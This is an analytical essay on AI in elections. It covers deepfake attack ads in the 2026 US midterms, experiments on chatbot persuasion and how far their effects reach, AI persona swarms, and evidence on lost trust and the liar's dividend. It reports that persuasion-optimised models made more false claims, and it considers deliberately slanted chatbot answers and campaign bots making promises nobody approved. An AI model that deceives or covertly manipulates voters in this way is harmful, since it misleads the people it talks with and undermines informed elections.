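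Most of the ads attacked someone. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (Xinhua, 2026) gives more examples, though Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to make American elections look disorderly. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that celebrated the attacks of 11 September. Another, aimed at Republican voters, showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. By June, *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) had already found campaigns placing candidates in all sorts of fictitious situations.

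Several of these ads appeared in the Texas race between the Republican Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six in a few days, including one in which a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". Paxton's own campaign used a subtler method, described in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). Its artificial Talarico delivered statements that the real one had made, but with some of the wording altered and some of the context missing. Such an ad is harder to answer than an outright invention, because the candidate has to explain which parts are true.

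Talarico responded by making the ads an issue. In one ad, he walked through a warehouse of televisions playing them and said he didn't need AI because the truth about Paxton was bad enough. Another was labeled "Made by humans, not AI". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, finds the same division across the country, with Republicans embracing AI ads and Democrats campaigning against them. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own.

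It isn't clear which side the ads helped. If a fake wins over 5,000 voters but offends 6,000 others into voting for its target, it has helped the target. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, in what it describes as speculation, that some of these videos are instead meant for people who already support the candidate and will share them or send money. Its example is Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, whose cartoonish videos spread nationally, mostly among people who couldn't vote there.

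Foreign operators were also active, on a smaller scale. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven fictitious reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who says the copy was convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. That shows that editors believed the stories, but it doesn't show how many voters read them or changed their minds.

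The officials who would normally warn the public about such operations had less help than before. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that American elections had become much more secure over two decades, especially after Russian hacking attempts in 2016. But he said that in the past year and a half the federal government had withdrawn much of the training, free security services and shared intelligence it used to give the states. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports weaker cooperation. Norden added that many local officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust the federal government. State officials say they filled the gaps themselves. In the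 toy model of resilience, this is a move from outside repair towards self-repair, which is the kind that can fail suddenly.

The first figures after the vote concern money. Deck reports that 90 per cent of the AI-made ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, up from 80 per cent in Wesleyan's September count, although Democratic uses of AI may have been harder to spot. These figures don't measure how many votes the ads moved. Studies that could estimate this usually take a year or more, and some of the evidence may take longer to emerge. In 2016, for example, Trump's campaign seemed to be neglecting data, and the public learned only later how heavily it had relied on digital advertising and voters' Facebook data. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) cites that case to warn that the most important uses of AI in 2026 may also stay hidden for some time.

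### Why outcomes are hard to attribute

Suppose a million people vote in a Senate race and one candidate wins by 10,000 votes. Switching 5,000 voters from the winner to the loser would have produced a tie. If a third of the voters saw a fake, it would have had to switch only 1.5 per cent of them. A researcher would need to question about 17,000 people who saw the fake and 17,000 who didn't to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. An ordinary opinion poll questions about a thousand people in total.

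Even a survey of 34,000 people would not settle the question, because people did not see the fake at random. Campaigns aim ads at voters they hope to move, and people share videos with like-minded friends, so those who saw it would have voted differently from the rest anyway. The study of Rwandan radio avoided this problem by comparing places that received the signal with places where hills blocked it. Researchers can sometimes do the same with television ads by comparing neighbouring counties in different broadcasting areas, and somebody may well try this with the 2026 ads. They can't do this with a TikTok video because its reach has no such boundary.

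In a close election, even a fake that sways few voters can change the outcome. In Romania's first round, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the candidates in second and third place. At that margin, a rainstorm, a late endorsement or one popular video could each have decided who reached the runoff, and more than one could have been decisive at once. That a fake changed the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the fake was powerful. In a landslide, by contrast, a fake could deceive 100,000 people without visibly changing the result.

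### Which kinds of election harm could accumulate?

The harm people fear most is that fakes will change who wins an election, and small effects can add up to that. In 2024, Republicans won the US House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215. Their three closest wins had a combined margin of about 7,300 votes, so about 3,700 people in those districts could have given Democrats control by switching sides. If both parties used fakes equally, the effects would tend to cancel out. In 2026 the known ads came overwhelmingly from the Republican side, so any effect would mostly have been in one direction, helping Republicans or, if the backlash was stronger, hurting them.

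If AI fakes had a 1 per cent chance of changing the winner of any given national election, and there were 60 such elections a year (both numbers are invented), the chance of at least one changed winner would be about 45 per cent every year. Probably nobody would ever know which election it was. But changed winners in different countries would do little combined harm unless they had something in common, such as a foreign sponsor who backed the same kind of candidate everywhere. Voters can also remove a government at the next election, which limits how long the damage lasts unless the winner stops holding fair elections.

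Annulled elections are rare and conspicuous. Romania had a new president within six months of its annulment, so the greater danger is the precedent. Fakes that persuade few voters can still overturn an election if a court accepts them as grounds for annulment. Suspicious accounts and artificial videos will appear in practically every election from now on, and a government that has lost a vote could use them as a reason to cancel it. That could happen in many countries without any increase in the number of fakes, and it would do the most harm where judges already answer to the government.

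The third harm is that voters lose confidence in a sound result. This harm is the most likely to accumulate, because a new election does not necessarily repair it. Doubt about one count can persist into the next, and both sides can lose confidence at once, so there is no reason to expect the effects to cancel out. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that Americans were losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI made this worse. How much worse is difficult to judge, because distrust would be high even without AI. Norden points out that the president and his administration themselves repeat many of the falsehoods about American elections, and no anonymous deepfake has an audience that large. Election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of such falsehoods, and Norden attributes only part of that to AI.

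## How far can AI persuasion move a whole population?

Researchers can measure a message's effect in an experiment by choosing at random who sees it, which they can't do in a real election. More than 100,000 people have taken part in such experiments with chatbots since 2024, and a good many changed their minds. But the researchers paid people to have these conversations, so how far the results apply to a whole country depends mostly on how many voters would have similar conversations without being paid.

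### What one conversation does

The largest experiments are by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the journal version, they report that a 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more.

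The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that looked like facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to pick each reply. This raised the effect of a small free model, of the kind that runs on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same on their own computer, where no developer could cut off their access.

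The same methods made the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation. The false claims don't seem to cause the persuasion, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones.

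Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues in a study published in *Nature* at the same time. They randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Two months before the 2024 election, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already knew a lot about Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one point.

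The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared chatbots with elite debaters and professional canvassers and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots beat the debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

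Two other studies found no clear advantage in conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot did no better than a three-minute video of a teacher or, in a second experiment, a short campaign advertisement. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear gain from tailoring the message or making it interactive. The length of the replies may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the debaters' AI opponent wrote in one reply.

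| Experiment | Participants | Comparison group | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British issues | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points for leading models | 36 to 42% after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | People given the rival candidate's chatbot | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | About a third after a month (US) |
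| Chen and colleagues, first study, US immigration policy | 5,198 | Unrelated video | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against experts | 4,055 in the studies of opinion | Chat about a neutral topic | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Changing people's opinions does not necessarily change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking with a chatbot. The share who signed was higher among people the chatbot had tried to persuade than among those who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another. The chatbot instructions that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came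 from people who already sympathised with the cause. The chatbots seem to have mobilised supporters more than they converted opponents. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so the effect on turnout may be smaller.

If people act as soon as they are persuaded, it hardly matters how quickly the effect fades. In the experiment that compared AI with canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Less than five months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give, but the charity still had the money from the first one. A swindler would also keep any money people sent before the effect faded.

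### From the laboratory to the electorate

For elections, a rough estimate needs three numbers:

shift in the vote = effect on each person reached × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a candidate by 3 percentage points among the people it reaches, it reaches 5 per cent of voters, and 40 per cent of the effect lasts until election day. The overall shift is 3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06 percentage points, or 90,000 people in an election with 150 million voters. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by 180,000 votes, which is enough to decide a very close election but far too few for most others.

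The formula treats a point on an opinion scale as a percentage point of the vote, but someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 20 still votes for Trump. In the American experiment, the shift in points was nonetheless close to the share of people who reported a changed voting intention, which was about one in 25, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Those people may not have voted as they said they would.

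| Case | Effect (points) | Voters reached | Share that lasts | Shift in the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 5% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Nothing fades before election day | 3 | 5% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Most persuasive AI of 2025 | 16 | 5% | 40% | 0.32 |
| Half of voters reached | 3 | 50% | 40% | 0.60 |
| All voters reached | 3 | 100% | 40% | 1.20 |
| Most persuasive AI, half of voters | 16 | 50% | 40% | 3.20 |

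Stopping the persuasive effect from fading multiplies the result by two and a half, using the best persuader by about five, and reaching everyone by 20. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

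Even 5 per cent may be too high. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73, fewer than 1 per cent, said at least two things to the chatbot. The researchers estimate that if the advertisement reached 130 million American adults and people responded at the same rate, it would win about 57,000 votes, a shift of 0.04 percentage points. At the prices they paid, this would cost around $4 million, less than advertisers spent in an average day on the Texas Senate race in September 2026. The main obstacle is therefore most people's unwillingness to discuss politics with a machine, rather than the cost.

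Chen and colleagues also estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertising. This comparison unfairly favours the chatbot. They assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive outside the laboratory, but that only 1 per cent of a video's effect would survive on YouTube, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the experts' median estimate of 14 per cent, a vote won by video costs about $7.

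Repetition could make a small effect larger. If a voter has a monthly conversation that moves them three points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect survives from each month to the next, the total climbs towards a modest ceiling of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 5 points. But in the contest with human experts, about a seventh of the effect was left after ten months, whereas nothing measurable would have been left if 60 per cent had disappeared every month. Part of the effect may therefore fade much more slowly than the rest and could build up over years. The estimate of what was left is imprecise (anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points), and none of these experiments repeated the same argument to the same people month after month.

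### Why the effect might stay small

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), the best-known argument against alarm, predates most of these experiments. It argued that fears of AI making false content more plentiful, polished and personalized were overblown.

*Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that false content was already plentiful and that its influence is limited by how many people want it. Somebody who distrusts the newspapers can already find more false stories than anyone has time to read, so a million more make little difference. The paper adds that polish may not help either, since it can make a fake look less authentic. A shaky phone video may be more convincing than a perfect one. Personalized messages still have to reach the right people, who mostly don't pay attention to them.

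Much of this argument has held up well. Personalisation added very little in the British experiments, and *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections. But in 2023 it was also fair to say that nobody had shown AI to be unusually persuasive, and that is no longer true. The argument, which once rested on both weak persuasion and scarce attention, now has to rest mainly on scarce attention.

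People also look for material that fits their views. This limits whom a chatbot can reach, but the people it does reach can still be persuaded. In the 2026 contest, 48 per cent of those who opposed the chatbot's position at the start supported it by the end, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with a human persuader. Outside a paid study, most people who disagreed with the chatbot would probably end the conversation early.

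Competition between campaigns should cancel out some of the effect, but it would cancel all of it only if both sides reached equally many people and persuaded them equally well. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters by 1.5. If the electorate were evenly divided, each chatbot reached 5 per cent of the other candidate's supporters, and a third of each effect lasted, Harris would gain about 0.02 points. Most of the combined effect would cancel out, and the remainder would be tiny at this level of reach.

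The false claims don't cancel out, however. A voter who talks with both chatbots may end up where she started but have heard twice as many inaccurate statements as she would have from one. She probably won't notice, since people in the 2026 experiments who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up. A contest between chatbots can therefore leave the public worse informed without changing any votes.

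### Three ways round the reach problem

People now consult chatbots by choice. Of the three replies to Simon and his colleagues, this one has the most data behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. Nobody has to buy an advertisement to start one. If a quarter of voters asked a chatbot about an election, its slanted answers moved them by half a point, and 40 per cent of that effect lasted, the lasting shift across all voters would be 0.05 points. That is nearly as large as the starting case in the table, and few users would notice a slant that small.

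But somebody would have to introduce the slant, and the evidence on use and persuasion doesn't show that anyone has. The companies that build the most popular chatbots are best placed to do it, but that would be one company's decision, and so a danger of concentrated power rather than diffuse misuse. A thousand propagandists with their own retrained models would count as diffuse misuse, but they would have to find their own audiences and would again face the problem of people scrolling past their messages.

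Campaigns already have voters' phone numbers. In the 2026 cycle, some used bots trained to sound like the candidate, which can text with thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a company called Convos texted more than 1 million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Recipients could reply at any time with questions about the campaign.

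A campaign that texts a million voters won't get a million conversations. If one voter in a hundred replied and talked for a while, as with the Meta advertisement, and 5 points of the effect lasted, the campaign would gain about 500 votes. If one in ten did, it would gain 5,000. Evidence on how these bots affect real votes is missing. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that it is hard to establish how many campaigns use them, and that some people in the industry think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

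A campaign that uses a bot to answer voters' questions isn't misusing AI, and some voters may find the bot useful. But *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that the bot could say something untrue or make promises the candidate never approved. Reporters and opponents can check a false statement in a television advertisement, but one in a private text may have only a single reader, who has no particular reason to doubt it.

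The third reply doesn't depend on long conversations. In January 2026, a policy article in *Science* warned of AI swarms, groups of AI-controlled personas that pose as ordinary people online. One operator could run thousands of them, and they could test millions of small variations to find the most persuasive messages, according to UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). Older networks of fake accounts were easy to spot because they tended to post the same text repeatedly. These personas would coordinate with one another, respond to what people say and keep up a consistent story.

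According to Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is synthetic consensus, the illusion that many people agree. People often form their opinions based on what others around them seem to think. Someone who would never spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot may still read a dozen comments under a local news story and conclude that the whole town is against the new mosque. The effect on each reader might be small, but the comments reach people who weren't looking for politics.

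This reply has the least data. The article describes what the technology makes possible and proposes safeguards, but it doesn't measure how far a swarm moves opinion, so two of the three numbers in the formula are missing. The third, reach, isn't guaranteed, because a platform still has to show the comments to people. Operators could fake agreement before AI could do it for them, as with the TikTok accounts in Romania, so the uplift from AI is only what a swarm achieves beyond that.

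Competition may also weaken swarms more than it weakens chatbots, because two rival chatbots can each persuade the people they talk to, but two rival swarms in the same forum can't each make its view look like the consensus. Readers would see an argument, and if they found out that the accounts were run by AI, they might stop believing the real people there as well.

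## Do fakes wear away trust, and does lost trust break institutions?

Fakes can do harm without persuading anyone if they make people doubt things that are true. Some people fear this slow damage more than any single deception. They argue that fakes lead the public to distrust whatever it sees and hears, and that courts, elections and health services then begin to fail because they depend on trust. Researchers have tested in experiments whether fakes cause distrust, but the evidence that distrust makes institutions fail comes mostly from comparisons between countries, where cause and effect are hard to tell apart.

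### From fakes to distrust

Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, describe a spiral in which fabricated videos make people uncertain, uncertain people become distrustful and then cynical, and cynics take less care over what they share. They tested the first steps in an experiment published in 2020, which showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. One version revealed that a comedian was supplying the voice, and the other two did not. In each group, only 15 to 17 per cent said that Obama had really used the insult. But 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw an unexplained fake said they didn't know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the explanation, and people who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media.

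The effect on trust was tiny. The unexplained fakes raised the share of unsure people by 0.085, and unsure people scored 0.175 lower on trust, so the fall in trust through uncertainty was 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 on the researchers' scale. The experiment randomly assigned which video people saw but not whether they felt unsure, so the link between uncertainty and trust is only a correlation. Everyone also watched some version of the deepfake, so the results can't show whether seeing a fake lowers trust compared with not seeing one.

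Most people hear about AI fakes more often than they knowingly meet one, and the warnings may themselves affect trust. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested one such warning by showing some of its 897 Canadian participants a video on how to make political disinformation with AI. All participants then judged eight news items, four genuine and four artificial. The odds of calling an item fake were 16 per cent higher in the warned group than in the control group. If the control group had called half the items fake, the warned group would have called about 54 per cent fake, or one extra item for every three people. The warning made people doubt true and false news alike, and they were no better at telling them apart. Even this small effect is uncertain, because the groups did not differ on the researchers' more formal measures of bias and accuracy.

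Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested what people do once they have doubts. They gave 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, one of two quizzes. One asked which photographs AI had made, and readers got only 28 per cent of the answers right. The other asked where photographs had been taken. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers ordinarily vary, and political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. Trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche*, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, though the abstract of their working paper gives 0.1.

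Yet these readers' daily visits to the newspaper rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. The researchers argue that fakes make every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage, so it becomes more valuable compared with the alternatives even as people trust it a little less.

That is encouraging for newspapers that people already trust. But 94 per cent of the participants were subscribers, and on average participants rated their trust in the paper at 2.9 out of 3. Visits rose among heavy readers and did not change among light ones. People who get their news from strangers' videos may have no trusted source to go back to. The worry also seems to have faded. When the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no effect on concern about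 misinformation.

### The liar's dividend

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), through five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched an offensive remark that a real politician had made, then saw an invented response from the politician. In some versions the politician claimed that nobody could know what was true any more, and in others that opponents had made the story up.

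Both claims worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The gains came from both parties' voters and from independents. Three of the four tests against video showed no benefit. The exception was a claim that blamed opponents, which the researchers tested just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high.

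So the dividend was smallest where the theory of deepfakes predicts it should be largest. But these experiments ended in November 2022, and people have seen much better artificial video since then. A newer study, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), seems to contradict the result. Participants saw video evidence against a politician, followed by either a false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. Those who saw the false claim thought the politician was a better leader. But Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, and an apology, unlike silence, confirms the scandal. The newer result may partly show that apologising makes people think less of a politician.

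It is also doubtful that much of the dividend comes from AI. In the experiment where Schiff and colleagues included a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, it did not do significantly worse than claiming the story was fake. Politicians could issue plain denials long before deepfakes existed. A fact-check after a false claim of fakery removed most of the gain.

The lies also did not damage trust in the media, compared with silence. Trust was already low, with only 23 to 33 per cent of people in the control groups saying they trusted the media, and each participant saw only one or two such denials. People who heard one every week for ten years might react differently, but nobody has tested this.

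### What the trust surveys show

If fakes were wearing trust away quickly, long-running surveys should show trust declining faster since generative AI arrived. Every year, the Reuters Institute at Oxford University asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time. Its last survey before ChatGPT was in early 2022.

| Country | 2015 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 68% | 69% | 67% |
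| Germany | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 51% | 34% | 35% |
| United States | 32% | 26% | 30% |

In Britain, trust fell by 17 percentage points in the seven years before ChatGPT and did not fall in the three years after. In Germany, it kept falling at about the same pace as before. In Finland, it hardly changed, although Finns have access to the same internet. Across all the countries in the survey, trust stayed at 40 per cent from 2023 to 2025.

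Trust in government has been falling for even longer. In 1964, 77 per cent of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. By 2022, the Pew Research Center put the figure at around 20 per cent. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries. It found that in democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose. People seem to have lost faith in politicians rather than in institutions generally.

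These figures rule out a sudden collapse caused by AI, but not a small effect. A lasting fall of 0.05 standard deviations, the size that the German newspaper quiz produced, would lower trust from 40 per cent to about 38, which is within the margin of error for a survey of 2,000 people per country. Trust might also have recovered without the fakes, and no survey can show whether it would have.

### How harmful are the fakes in circulation?

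Most fakes probably have no effect, but surveys of trust treat them all alike. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) classified 112 false items that AI had, or might have, made or altered. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated all of them between January 2025 and March 2026. Such items made up 24 per cent of the charity's fact-checks in that period, up from 8 per cent a year earlier.

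The researchers asked four questions about each item, one at a time. As soon as an item failed one, they set it aside as having little or no potential for specific harm.

| Question | Items set aside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong about something important? | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when he really was in custody |
| Would acting on it have serious consequences? | 19 | Rishi Sunak, by then out of office, in a hospital bed |
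| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and mostly sceptical comments |
| Could those who believed it act on it? | 6 | Dubai's tallest tower on fire, which people in Dubai knew to be false |

The remaining 46 items, or 41 per cent, could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as fraud, abuse or damage to health. The researchers thought two of them could trigger unrest or help justify it. One was a picture of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which Elon Musk shared and which received more than 1.7 million views. The other purported to show British vigilantes slashing migrants' boats.

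Audience size was a poor guide to potential harm. More than half of the items with at least a million views had little or no potential to cause harm. A video in which a Conservative MP appeared to defect to another party had only about 2,000 views, yet it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. A fake with few views can therefore matter if it reaches the right people, and counting views will miss it.

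The 41 per cent does not measure the share of AI fakes that are harmful, because Full Fact picks claims that it thinks are worth checking. The sample therefore leaves out many harmless fakes and whatever circulates in private groups. The fact-checkers said without qualification that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also say they identified potential harm and did not prove that any of it happened.

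They report that 94 of the items were substantially false. They count all 94 as giving the public a further reason to distrust information, but only because they class every false item that way. They did not measure whether people who saw the items trusted anything less, so their finding on trust is weaker than it looks.

Britain's 2024 riots show that unrest can start with little help from AI. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, false posts gave the killer an invented name and called him an asylum seeker. The posts were ordinary text that anyone could have typed, and the rumour was enough to set off riots, though a vivid fake picture might have made them worse.

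### From distrust to failing institutions

The most worrying evidence on whether lost trust breaks institutions comes from the pandemic. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and raising trust between people to that level would have prevented 40 per cent.

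The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. If deaths had fallen by the same 13 per cent as infections, about 2 million fewer people would have died, which is twice the threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. But the gap in trust between most countries and Denmark is far larger than any effect fakes have had in an experiment. If fakes lowered trust by a twentieth of that gap (an invented figure), about 100,000 more people would die in a pandemic of the same size. That would still pass OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, with a virus as the immediate cause. Kasirzadeh's account of weakened resilience is most convincing in cases like this.

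The comparison between countries can't establish that trust saved those lives. Denmark also has good hospitals and generous sick pay, and governments earn trust by handling a crisis well. A case from Pakistan is better evidence of causation. In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the story in propaganda against vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, found that vaccination then fell more in districts where Islamist parties had more support, by an extra 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of support. One deception changed whether parents vaccinated their children, but a government had actually carried it out, propagandists spread the news, and parents had some reason to be suspicious.

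Tax collection can survive a good deal of cynicism when the tax office gets its figures from employers and banks. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied audits of more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark. Even in that trusting country, people hid a large share of the income that only they reported, but almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported. Where payment does depend on goodwill, losing that goodwill can do lasting damage. Many Britons refused to pay the poll tax of 1990, which they thought unfair, and evasion of local taxes took years to subside after the government abolished the poll tax.

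The link between lost trust and lower turnout is even weaker. In 2020, only about a fifth of Americans trusted the federal government, yet about two-thirds of those eligible voted, the highest share in more than a century. Some people vote because they distrust whoever is in charge. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) pooled many studies and found that trust is linked to turnout, party choice and compliance with the law, but the links are mostly modest and the evidence is largely correlational.

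Low trust alone rarely seems to bring down a democracy. After the financial crisis, trust in parliament fell below 15 per cent in both Greece and Spain. Voters abandoned the old parties, but both countries kept holding free elections. Unemployment and budget cuts came before the distrust, which suggests that they helped cause it. In *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023), the political scientist Larry Bartels argues that the public in Hungary and Poland had not turned against democracy when their leaders began to dismantle it for their own reasons.

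If Bartels is right, how much leaders can get away with matters more than average trust. The liar's dividend could therefore damage institutions without making the whole country cynical. A president who wants to ignore a court may only need supporters to have an excuse to disbelieve a recording of an illegal order. No study has shown AI fakes producing this effect on that scale, but it is a shorter route to institutional damage than the slow spread of doubt through a population.

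### Do recordings still keep people honest?

Philosophers disagree about whether deepfakes threaten more than trust in news. Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support the practice of taking people at their word. They correct false testimony afterward, as when the White House tapes showed that Richard Nixon had lied about Watergate. They also discourage people from lying about public events, because somebody may have filmed what happened. If recordings become easy to dismiss, even people who have never been deepfaked have less reason to tell the truth.

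Don Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, makes a related argument in terms of information. A video is evidence of an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. As fakes become common, that difference shrinks, and even genuine videos carry less information. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

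credibility = pg / (pg + (1 − p)f)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus the credibility of a genuine recording. The credibility of a video depends on three probabilities: p, the probability before anyone sees the video that the event happened; g, the probability that a genuine video would surface if it had happened; and f, the probability that a convincing fake would surface if it hadn't. Suppose p is 0.2 and g is 0.1, both invented figures. If f is 0.001, the video is 96 per cent credible and the dividend is 4 per cent. If f rises to 0.02, credibility drops to 56 per cent and the dividend rises to 44 per cent, although nobody has tampered with the video.

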